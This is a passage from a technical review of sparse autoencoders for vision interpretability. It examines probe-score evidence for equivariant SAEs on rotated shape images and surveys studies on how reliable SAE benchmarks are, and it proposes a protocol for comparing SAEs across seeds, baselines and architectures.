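| 4 | 2 | 0.503 / 0.595 | 0.303 / 0.626 | 0.111 / 0.181 | 0.112 / 0.260 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.667 / 0.745 | 0.563 / 0.760 | 0.274 / 0.405 | 0.343 / 0.509 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.719 / 0.770 | 0.642 / 0.793 | 0.362 / 0.465 | 0.439 / 0.574 |
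| 4 | 16 | 0.711 / 0.771 | 0.647 / 0.798 | 0.381 / 0.467 | 0.464 / 0.572 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.343 / 0.432 | 0.081 / 0.450 | 0.017 / 0.112 | 0.007 / 0.096 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.517 / 0.600 | 0.311 / 0.630 | 0.122 / 0.243 | 0.122 / 0.309 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.664 / 0.734 | 0.551 / 0.767 | 0.289 / 0.430 | 0.351 / 0.507 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.779 / 0.835 | 0.747 / 0.863 | 0.539 / 0.609 | 0.602 / 0.696 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.824 / 0.869 | 0.806 / 0.891 | 0.629 / 0.665 | 0.689 / 0.736 |

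The equivariant SAE scores higher than the other SAE in every comparison, but the comparisons at short truncation lengths mean little. At a length of 1, both SAEs score below the floor on S and SP. At a length of 2, the equivariant SAE scores about 0.60 on S, roughly what a probe gets by always answering yes. Its first clear advantage on S comes at a length of 4. When TopK is 8, that advantage shrinks from 0.07 to 0.045 by a length of 16.

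The effect of adding flips depends on the task group. At TopK 4 and truncation 4, flips leave the equivariant versions' advantage on S at 0.08 but raise their advantage on SO from 0.20 to 0.34. A baseline beats all three equivariant versions in only one of the 80 combinations of TopK, truncation length, symmetry and task group. The exception is SP with flips, TopK 8 and truncation 16, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.639 and the best equivariant version 0.599. One would expect extra latents to help in this setting, since more of them can be active and the probe can use more entries.

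### Where the rotation comes from

The scores on orientation tasks are harder to interpret, because computing Mᵖ requires the number of quarter turns p, which invariant latents don't contain. In the two-entry example, the latent is 1 whichever way the C faces. If a researcher supplies p = 1, the reconstruction becomes (0, 1), and a probe can recover the orientation from it, but only because the researcher supplied that information.

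Erdogan and Lucic describe the probes' input as "M-transformed reconstructions" but do not explain how they obtained p for each image. The simplest explanation is that they used the true value, since they generated the rotations themselves. Anyone relying on the scores should check this inference in their published code.

The scores fit the inference. The best possible F1 on SO without any information about rotation would average 0.44 over the 28 tasks, and the equivariant SAEs reach 0.76 with four entries and 0.89 with 16. The probes might have gotten this information from the latents, since the training only encourages the latents to be invariant. But when Erdogan and Lucic probed the latents directly in the 2025 version, the scores dropped on the tasks that depend on rotation, as they expected.

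A second sign is that the SO scores closely follow the S scores. All four shapes rotate together, so a probe that can identify the rotation can detect an upward-facing C by checking for the right rotation and then for a C. If it detects a C equally well at every rotation, its precision and recall are the same on both tasks, because a C is as common among images with the right rotation as in the whole set. F1 on SO then equals F1 on S.

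The equivariant SAE's two scores in the table differ by at most 0.033. For the ordinary SAE, SO is 0.23 lower than S at TopK 4 with one entry, and 0.10 lower with four. The gap nearly closes at TopK 8 with 16 entries, because the turn is visible in the drawings and a good enough reconstruction preserves it. An accurate estimate of p would produce the same pattern as the true value, so the pattern can't be used to distinguish them.

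Access to p also raises the floors. A probe with information about the turn but not the shapes can answer yes to an SO question whenever the turn is right. This gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 41%, which raises the SO floor from an F1 of 0.21 to 0.59. The SPO floor rises from 0.07 to 0.22, and the S and SP floors don't change.

| Tasks | Floor without p | Ordinary SAE | Floor with p | Equivariant SAE |
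|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.59 | 0.667 | 0.59 | 0.745 |
| SO | 0.21 | 0.563 | 0.59 | 0.760 |
| SP | 0.22 | 0.274 | 0.22 | 0.405 |
| SPO | 0.07 | 0.343 | 0.22 | 0.509 |

At TopK 4 and truncation 4, the ordinary SAE scores 0.35 above its floor on SO, and the equivariant SAE scores 0.17 above its own. If p was supplied, the equivariant SAE's large advantage on SO is therefore not evidence that it represents orientation better.

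Averaged over the four groups, as in the paper's main comparison, the equivariant SAE scores 0.605 at this setting and the ordinary SAE 0.462. SO and SPO account for nearly two thirds of the difference, and S for about a seventh. But the S result is the most reliable, because the answers in S don't depend on rotation. If anything, applying Mᵖ probably makes S harder, since the probe has to recognise each shape in four rotated versions of the reconstruction. The equivariant SAE's advantage of 0.05 to 0.08 on S, at truncation lengths of 4 or more, is the best evidence for it in this experiment.

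### A like-for-like comparison

In some applications it is right to supply the transformation. For example, Jin and colleagues wanted to generate a new view of an object after a rotation chosen by the user. But a probe is supposed to show what the representation contains, so the rotation has to come from the activation or be available to every method.

*Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* (Winter, Bertolini and colleagues, 2022) describes an autoencoder that splits each input into an invariant code and a predicted transformation, such as a rotation. The decoder reconstructs a canonical version of the input from the code, and the predicted transformation turns it to match the input. The reconstruction error trains both parts together, so the rotations don't need labels. The network can learn its own canonical orientation, which may differ between training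 runs.

For the shape battery, four comparisons would separate the possible explanations:

1. **Probe the latents and the canonical reconstruction without applying M.** This measures what the invariant part contains. S is the relevant group, and a high SO score would mean that the latents are not really invariant.
2. **Estimate p from the raw activation.** A classifier fitted on the training images predicts the turn, and the researcher uses its predictions on the test images. At least one shape with four orientations appears in 99.6% of drawings, so the estimate could be very accurate if the base model keeps the information. The SO scores might then hardly fall.
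3. **Give p to the baselines as well.** Four extra inputs, one for each possible turn, are enough, and they shouldn't count towards the truncation length. An ordinary SAE has to use some of its few entries to convey the turn, while the equivariant SAE would get it free.
4. **Undo the rotation before an ordinary SAE.** Multiplying the activation by M another 4 − p times completes a full circle and brings it back to the canonical orientation. An ordinary SAE trained on canonical activations can then encode it, and Mᵖ turns the result back. If this does as well as the equivariant SAE, the benefit comes from knowing the rotation, and the invariant encoder adds nothing.

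All of these should include linear probes, because the reported scores come from trees. For the 2025 version, Erdogan and Lucic also fitted logistic regression and nearest-neighbour probes, but reported the trees. A tree can easily combine "the turn is right" with "there is a C", which helps it exploit a supplied rotation. The scores should also be compared with those of probes on the raw activations, which Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge often do better than probes on SAEs.

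### The toy model

One experiment avoids the problem because its probes take the latents as input. Erdogan and Lucic generated artificial 16-dimensional activations from 8, 16, 18 or 32 known directions. Each direction was active with probability one divided by the number of directions, so on average one was active. They then transformed each whole activation with a fixed matrix M. With four possible transformations and 32 directions, an ordinary SAE must represent 128 directions in a 16-dimensional space.

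The three metrics are recovery, detection and squared reconstruction error. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between the true directions and the SAE directions matched to them one to one, where 1 is perfect. Detection is the F1 score of a logistic regression that uses the best one or four latents to predict whether a true direction is active.

As the number of directions grew, the equivariant SAEs did better than the baselines on recovery and detection, although their reconstructions were worse. The results were similar with 8, 16 and 32 transformations. In a harder version, Erdogan and Lucic chose at random which of the four transformed copies of each direction to call canonical. The latent invariance SAE then gave these averages over five runs:

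| Directions | Reconstruction error | Recovery | F1, one latent | F1, four latents | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 0.930 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.842 | 0.12 |
| 18 | 0.094 | 0.861 | 0.678 | 0.841 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.093 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.630 | 0.06 |

All the scores are far above the floor. The one-latent scores have standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.14 across runs, so the differences between 8, 16 and 18 directions are not meaningful.

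The toy data satisfy the equivariant SAE's assumptions exactly, because one matrix describes every transformation and acts on all directions at once. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and that ordinary SAEs have trouble with such data. It does not test whether a real network's activations have this structure.

### Galaxies and blood cells

The other two tests use the galaxy photographs (GalaxyMNIST) and the blood-cell images (MLL23). The labels in each dataset are equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the galaxies and 5.6% for the cells. The base model for the galaxies was a convolutional network pretrained on a million galaxy images, and the SAEs took the 256 channel values at each position of a middle layer as a separate input. The base model for the cells was DinoBloom, a version of DINOv2 trained on more than 380,000 blood-cell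 images, and the SAEs took its class token as input. The probes were logistic regressions.

As with the S tasks, the labels don't depend on rotation, so supplying p can't reveal the answer. Erdogan and Lucic report that the equivariant SAEs again produced more useful features than the baselines but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Photographs raise two difficulties that the drawings don't. First, a galaxy has no natural upright position, so its canonical orientation is just the one in which its image was stored. The encoder can't determine that orientation from a new image, so the best it can do under the canonical loss is approximate an average over the possible orientations, which may explain some of the poorer reconstruction. Second, rotating an image moves its contents to other grid positions, so the activation at one position has to be paired with the activation at the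 rotated position. Gorton did this by tracking the same point through every rotation and flip, using only points inside a circle to avoid the edges.

### Better reconstruction, worse probes

Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction quality can be inversely correlated with how useful an SAE's features are. Their results support a cautious version of this claim, that one SAE can reconstruct better than another and still give worse probes. This happened in the toy model, in the vision transformer on the shape images, and in the galaxy and blood-cell networks. But in the small MLP and convolutional network, the equivariant SAEs gave both better reconstructions and better probes than the narrow baselines.

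Among SAEs of one kind, reconstruction quality and S score seem to improve together. Raising TopK from 4 to 8 lets an SAE use more latents for each image, which almost certainly improves its reconstructions, and it also raised the ordinary SAE's S score with 16 entries from 0.711 to 0.824. So the two seem to conflict mostly when comparing SAEs with different training objectives, and an equivariant SAE has to give up some reconstruction accuracy to become invariant.

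Other work gives reasons to expect such conflicts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. They trained over 200 SAEs on language models and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations from nested subsets of their latents, reconstructed slightly worse but were much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. All four reconstructed the activations well, but BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a batch of inputs at a time, recovered only three of the directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but only 43% in a harder setting, where the SAEs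 found almost only the most common ones.

Two SAEs can even have identical reconstructions and different latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length one. Let Q be any rotation of the latents and W′ = WQ. Then

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so both autoencoders rebuild every activation in the same way. Suppose the first latent is 1 when there is a triangle and the second is 1 when there is a square. After a 45° rotation, a triangle alone gives (0.71, −0.71) and a square alone gives (0.71, 0.71). Both together give (1.41, 0), and an empty drawing gives (0, 0). No threshold on either new latent separates the drawings with a triangle from those without, although a linear probe on both latents still can. TopK SAEs are not linear, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, but it shows why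 reconstruction error can't tell us whether a concept has its own latent.

The published scores on the shape battery have the same limitation, because the probes are fitted to the reconstruction. Two SAEs with identical reconstructions would get identical scores, even if one had a latent for each shape and the other spread every shape over dozens. Testing whether an equivariant SAE has one latent for a C would require probes on a few latents. Erdogan and Lucic justify probing partly by citing Chanin (2026), who found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that probes on a few latents were the most reliable of the SAE measures tested. Chanin's probes were on latents in language models, so the finding may not apply to trees fitted to reconstructions.

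## Whether probe scores identify better sparse autoencoders

On the shape battery, the equivariant SAE got higher probe scores than the ordinary one. Whether that makes it a better SAE depends on what it is for. A researcher who wants to detect a concept that already has labels can fit a probe to the raw activations, so an SAE is worth training for this purpose only if it beats that probe. If the goal is instead to find the directions that the base model uses, there are no labels for them, and a probe score is only an indirect sign of success. Most careful tests of either use were done on language models, where every token has an activation, much as every patch does in a vision transformer.

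### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 text datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline ran on the front page. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, ranked SAE latents by the difference in their means between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128. They compared this with five kinds of probe on the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small MLPs.

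With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probes will beat the baselines by luck, so the researchers used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and compared the two test scores. The difference is the gain from having SAEs available.

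With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because the procedure may pick it for a validation score that was high by chance.

The researchers expected SAEs to help more when ordinary probes perform poorly, since a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested probes on altered inputs, such as sentences translated into another language. For flipped labels and altered inputs, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no gain on average in any of these settings and often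 did worse on the altered inputs.

One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A vision SAE could fail in the same way if its "triangle" latent responded only to filled triangles and the test drawings were outlines.

Pooling also affected the comparison. An earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's largest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni's team used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines also pooled, using a learned attention query. This matters for vision, where researchers often max pool latents over patches and compare them with a weaker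 readout of the raw activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that pooling doesn't explain every conflict between studies, which also differ in their layers, classifiers and choice of latents.

Later work supports the main result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text datasets and got 92.21% for both SAE latents and raw activations. The one unsupervised method that did better, at 92.38%, replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code of each input. Its gain of 0.17 points is about as large as the baseline's spread of 0.16 points.

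Labels help detect concepts even when every concept is a direction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial activations from known directions, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. Linear probes detected 4,096 of these directions with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The test is not specific to language, so there is little reason to expect vision SAEs to beat a well-fitted probe at detecting a known concept when labels are plentiful.

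### Known and unknown concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues write that some of their own early conclusions in favour of SAEs no longer held once they used proper baselines. They came to see inspecting data as the most promising use of latents. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent, which separated human writing from AI writing, responded mostly to punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

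The researchers later found both problems by using ordinary logistic regression too. SAEs still made the work easier because tools for describing latents already existed. An SAE can also show several clues at once, while a single probe tends to reveal only the strongest.

*Position* (2025) responds that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher knew beforehand. SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but still good at finding unknown ones, such as a feature of medical records that predicts an illness but nobody had thought to look for.

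Even an excellent SAE might lose to raw-activation probes for other reasons. The concept may be spread over many latents at the chosen layer and concentrated in a few at another. An ordinary probe can make up for a poor layer by combining hundreds of weak clues, which a probe on 16 latents can't do. Kantamneni's team acknowledges that a network's true features might give only a mild advantage.

If the aim is discovery, we shouldn't expect an SAE to beat a probe trained with labels. The 180 questions in the shape battery then test whether the SAE learned to represent shapes without labels, and the important comparison is with an SAE that has learned little or nothing.

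### Partly random SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes this comparison after a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known directions. In the test's harder setting, about 20 directions were active at a time, some in 6% of the activations and others in only a few per million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

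An SAE can explain much of its input while finding few of the underlying directions. Under the frequency distribution in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all the times that any direction is active, and learning these is enough to remove most of the error. This calculation doesn't depend on language, and images have rare features too.

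For real activations, where the true directions are unknown, the researchers trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder learns when to activate each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or more. After every training step, the researchers push back any direction that has strayed too far.
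- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance decides what each latent responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random initialization.

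The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The probing columns give accuracy on a benchmark of five datasets, where random guessing would get 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
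| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

The paper's main comparison, in the first two rows, is 0.69 against 0.72. This is less damaging than it seems, because a probe on latents never uses the decoder. The frozen-decoder SAE had a fully trained encoder, and its random decoder directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. A good probe score for this SAE shows that an encoder can learn useful latents even when the decoder's directions are arbitrary.

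The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for probing. It scored 0.083 below the trained SAE when probes used one latent and 0.118 below when they used five. Its one-latent score was still over 60% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's. The best of its 73,728 random latents is often a passable detector.

Across two language models and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAE's one-latent score was significantly higher than the random baseline's in 21 of 30 comparisons, so it is also an overstatement to say that random baselines "match" trained SAEs. Still, most of a probe score can come from something other than what the SAE learned, so interpreting the score requires a random baseline.

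For vision, the same researchers only compared example images for trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP, without using probes. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 looked clearer, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

Tests that involve the decoder can distinguish trained vision SAEs from partly random ones much more clearly. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each latent with the most similar one in an SAE trained from another seed, removed each of the two from the activations in turn, and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

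Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed Li's test, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, but those SAEs also had more latents active at once, so they differed from the trained ones in more than their directions. The test needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether a latent matches a human concept.

### Testing the benchmarks

Chanin audited the reliability of SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs on language models, including two probing benchmarks. One uses five datasets, as in the table above, and the other uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's team.

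**Repeating the evaluation.** Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any change in the score was noise. From the standard deviation s, he calculated how far apart two SAEs have to be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

minimum difference = t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

Here t is 2.78, the critical value of the t-distribution for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

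| Probing benchmark | Latents | Standard deviation | Minimum difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 datasets | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets | 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 5 datasets | 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 5 datasets | 5 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

Trained SAEs scored 0.72 and frozen-decoder SAEs 0.69. This gap is smaller than the 0.035 needed to tell two SAEs apart with single runs of the five-dataset benchmark, so it may reflect the benchmark's limited precision as much as any similarity between the SAEs.

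A good metric should improve as an SAE trains. Probe scores improved during training for four SAEs of different designs, while two other metrics in the suite declined at some settings. The probes on 113 datasets separated these four designs better than any other metric except those based on reconstruction.

Probe scores were much worse at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three seeds. The variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the 113-dataset score when probes used one or five latents, and the rest came from the training seed and from fluctuations during training. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. On the five-dataset benchmark with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the seed for 71%.

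Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true directions are known. He measured each SAE's quality by pairing its directions one to one with the true directions and averaging the cosine similarities. He then fitted probes for 92 questions about which directions were active and checked whether the probe scores ranked the SAEs in the same order as this measure.

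Probe scores identified better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fairly well. With four latents and questions about a single direction, the rank correlation between probe scores and true quality was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 16 latents it fell to 0.49, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on these questions while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Questions that combined two or three directions, such as "are both of these active?", were harder, and scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.87 with true quality at 16 latents.

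This probably carries over to shape images. Easy questions alone would give a mediocre SAE and a good one the same score, so when most SAEs score near the ceiling on "is there a triangle?", the researcher should allow fewer latents or ask about combinations, such as a triangle in the top left.

Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each latent wrote the wrong one. The probe score stayed at 0.881 because the probes use only the latents. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents scored 0.745. Shuffling the decoder would affect the scores of probes on the reconstruction, as in the shape battery, so those probes test something different from the benchmark that Chanin found most reliable.

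### Evidence from vision SAEs

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven metrics on 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and dataset. Probing was not among them. The metrics were:

- the share of latents that are active;
- the variance explained by the reconstruction;
- how closely the SAE's directions resemble real activations;
- how similar the directions are to one another;
- how similar the latents' activity is;
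- a monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike;
- the score from a language model that guesses each latent's meaning.

The researchers conclude that the metrics don't correlate, which is slightly too strong. Three of the 21 pairs of metrics had correlations beyond ±0.6. These were the pairs formed by the share of active latents and the two measures of the SAE's directions, and two of the three correlations had the opposite sign to what the researchers expected. The two metrics aimed most directly at interpretability, the monosemanticity and language-model scores, did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

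Every SAE in the study explained at least 89% of the variance, but the language-model score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK SAEs had the lowest score for all nine pairs of network and dataset, although TopK did best at recovering known directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. About 20% of latents were active at once in the vision SAEs, compared with 0.6% in that paper's artificial data, so TopK's low scores may reflect the sparsity level more than the TopK rule.

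The language-model score is only partly validated. In a survey of 16 people that covered only two latents, its agreement with human ratings across 14 images was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Adding a probe score to the 27 combinations would be easy and would test whether probes favour the vision SAEs that people find easier to understand.

### How the findings fit together

Differences in design explain much of why probing is the most reliable metric in one study but barely separates a trained SAE from a partly random one in another. Chanin's most reliable benchmark has 113 datasets, while the frozen baselines used five. The SAE with a frozen decoder could also still learn its encoder, which is the part the probes read. With a random encoder, both studies found a clear drop in the score, though the random SAE still scored well above guessing.

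A higher probe score is therefore reasonable evidence that one SAE's latents line up better with the tested concepts, if the gap exceeds the noise and the SAEs differ substantially. It is weak evidence for ranking variants of one design and no evidence that an SAE beats a probe on the raw activations. For vision, the studies above did not test how probe scores relate to human understanding.

### A protocol for comparing SAEs

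1. **Match the SAEs.** Give them the same number of latents, the same number of active latents, the same training images and encoders of the same depth. Otherwise a gap in the scores may come from any of these.

2. **Fit probes to the raw activations.** Tune them as carefully as the SAE probes. If the SAE's latents are pooled over patches, include an attentive probe among the baselines. To claim that SAEs are useful for detection, run the quiver of arrows and report the change in the test score.

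3. **Train random SAEs.** For probes on latents, use a frozen encoder with the same number of active latents. For probes on the reconstruction, add a frozen decoder, since both halves affect the score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three frozen versions on the same data and reading the gap separately for each metric.

4. **Use many tasks, and count the independent ones.** *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives a design for vision, with one yes-or-no task for every category in six image datasets. They cover objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions, for 1,808 tasks in all. It scores probes on one and five latents by average precision, whose floor is the base rate. That is about 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.14 on average for seven facial expressions, so the datasets need separate averages. On the shape battery, 180 tasks count for far fewer, because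 all the orientation tasks depend on the same turn.

5. **Resample whole families of tasks.** *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorted the 113 text tasks into 60 families of related concepts. It compared two SAEs task by task, averaged over ten probe seeds, and drew new sets of families 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. The new design scored 0.0039 lower in AUROC, with an interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower. A difference this small is detectable because both SAEs faced the same tasks. The interval says nothing about retraining, since the comparison used only one SAE of each kind.

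6. **Retrain every SAE from several seeds.** Rerunning the probes on one SAE misses the largest source of noise. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), retraining one kind of SAE five times gave a standard deviation of 0.004 on the 113 tasks with one latent, against the 0.001 that Chanin got by only repeating the evaluation of a different SAE.

7. **Calculate the minimum difference.** With S seeds for each SAE, Chanin's formula becomes

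   minimum difference = t × s × √(2/S)

   where t is the critical value for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom and s is the standard deviation across seeds. He rounds the result to 1.6 s for three seeds and 1.0 s for five, but the formula actually gives 2.3 s and 1.5 s. The table applies it to the retraining noise of 0.004 on 113 tasks and to the 0.026 of the trained SAE on five datasets.

| Seeds per SAE | Multiple of s | If s = 0.004 | If s = 0.026 |
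|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.016 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The equivariant SAE's advantage on the shape-presence tasks was between 0.045 and 0.08 at truncation lengths of four or more. With three seeds, the 0.045 gap is reliable only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 0.02.

8. **Say how large the difference is.** A reliable gap can still be too small to matter. One way to judge it is to place each score between the random SAE and the raw-activation probe:

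   share = (SAE score − random SAE score) / (raw-activation score − random SAE score)

If the random SAE scores 0.60 and a probe on the raw activations scores 0.90, two SAEs that score 0.72 and 0.75 close 40% and 50% of the gap. This share can exceed 100%, since probes on latents sometimes beat probes on the raw activations. If the random SAE scores nearly as well as the raw activations, the share becomes unstable, and the tasks are probably too easy for comparing SAEs.

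## Comparing convolutional, MLP and transformer networks

Erdogan and Lucic's published F1 scores for the shape battery are averages over three base models: a small MLP, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. The activations of these networks respond very differently when a drawing is rotated. Architecture may explain this, but the networks also differ in their training images, training task and size.

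### Three networks and a quarter turn

The MLP passes 4,096 pixels through two layers of 256 units, and two more layers rebuild the drawing. The convolutional network starts with two layers of 3 by 3 filters, and each layer halves the grid's height and width. A third layer has 256 filters that each cover the whole 16 by 16 grid that remains. Both networks learned to rebuild 10,000 generated drawings, which Erdogan and Lucic rotated at random during training.

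For the transformer, Erdogan and Lucic used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet from the TorchVision library and did not train it further.

They measured the effect of rotation by predicting a rotated drawing's activation from that of the unrotated drawing. The simplest prediction is that the activation stays the same. The other prediction uses the learned matrix M from the equivariant SAE.

| | MLP | Convolutional network | ViT-B/16 |
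|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10,000 drawings | 10,000 drawings | ImageNet photographs |
| Training task | rebuild the drawing | rebuild the drawing | name the object |
| Parameters | 2.2 million | 4.2 million | about 86 million |
| Entries per activation | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| R² if nothing changes | 0.668 | 0.176 | 0.950 |
| R² with the learned matrix | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.981 |

The 2025 version of the paper tested only the two small networks. Its no-change scores were 0.49 ± 0.03 for the MLP and 0.05 ± 0.08 for the convolutional network, and the learned matrix averaged 0.987. The MLP scored higher than the convolutional network in both versions. But the MLP's score rose by about six of its own standard deviations although its layers stayed the same size, so the score probably depends on details of the training or the calculation.

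A no-change score of 0.176 does not mean that rotation erases almost everything, because the score would be −1 if the activations before and after a turn were unrelated but equally spread out. In that case, the errors would be twice as large as the variation. The training loss for M also includes the full turn, which leaves a drawing unchanged. If the published averages include it too, the average scores for the other three rotations are lower, about −0.10 for the convolutional network, 0.56 for the MLP and 0.93 for the transformer.

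The transformer's 0.950 suggests that a quarter turn changes its activations little compared with the differences between drawings. But a score this high could also result from calculating R² with a single mean for all entries of the activation. If one entry is always near 10 and another always near 0, whatever the drawing, the gap between them would then count as variation, and predicting no change would score close to 1 even if rotation scrambled everything else. A network trained on photographs may well give all line drawings similar activations, so it matters whether the calculation used a separate mean for each entry.

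Even when R² is high, a probe might still recover the rotation, because the remaining 5% of the variation could clearly encode which way the drawing is turned.

### How much the learned matrix explains

The learned matrix has its lowest R² for the transformer, and R² understates the gap between the transformer and the other two networks. After rotation, predicting no change leaves 82.4% of the convolutional network's variation unexplained. The matrix accounts for 99% of that variation, and the figure for the MLP is also 99%. For the transformer, the matrix reduces the unexplained share from 5.0% to 1.9%, so it accounts for only 62% of what rotation changes.

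The near-perfect scores of the small networks may be due more to the drawings than to anything the networks learned. If each shape always has the same size and sits at the same point in its quadrant, a drawing is completely described by 112 yes-or-no numbers, one for each combination of shape, quadrant and orientation. A quarter turn only reorders these numbers, which a matrix can do. If an activation is a sum of separate contributions from the four shapes, and the 112 possible contributions are linearly independent, then some matrix predicts the effect of rotation exactly. Linear independence is possible here because an activation has 256 entries.

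Even an untrained linear layer produces such sums, because the drawing is itself a sum of four pictures that don't overlap. An untrained copy of each network would therefore be a useful baseline for the matrix, as it is for a probe. If random weights also gave an R² of 0.99, the fit would not be evidence of anything learned in training.

### Probes and reconstructions in each network

An ordinary SAE needs separate latents for different orientations only if rotation changes the activations. The equivariant SAE should therefore help most in the convolutional network and least in the transformer.

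The results fit this expectation, since the equivariant SAE had better reconstructions than the narrow ordinary SAE only in the two small networks. Its probe scores were better in all three networks. A separate F1 table for each network would show whether this gain was smallest in the transformer.

The 2025 version gives the most detail on the convolutional network. With a truncation length of 32, probes on the equivariant SAE's latents sometimes matched or beat probes on the raw activations at detecting which shapes were present. When the probes used reconstructions instead, an ordinary SAE with a two-layer encoder caught up only when 32 latents could be active at once. Results for the MLP were broadly similar.

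### Why the experiment does not isolate architecture

The base models fill only two cells of the table that a comparison of convolution and attention needs:

| | Rebuild drawings | Classify photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | small convolutional network | missing |
| Transformer | missing | ViT-B/16 |

Any difference between the two networks could come from their architecture or from their training. A network trained to reconstruct drawings must record which way each shape faces to get its output right, whereas one trained to name objects in photographs may discard the orientation. Training a small transformer on the drawings and adding a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would allow comparisons between architectures with the same kind of training.

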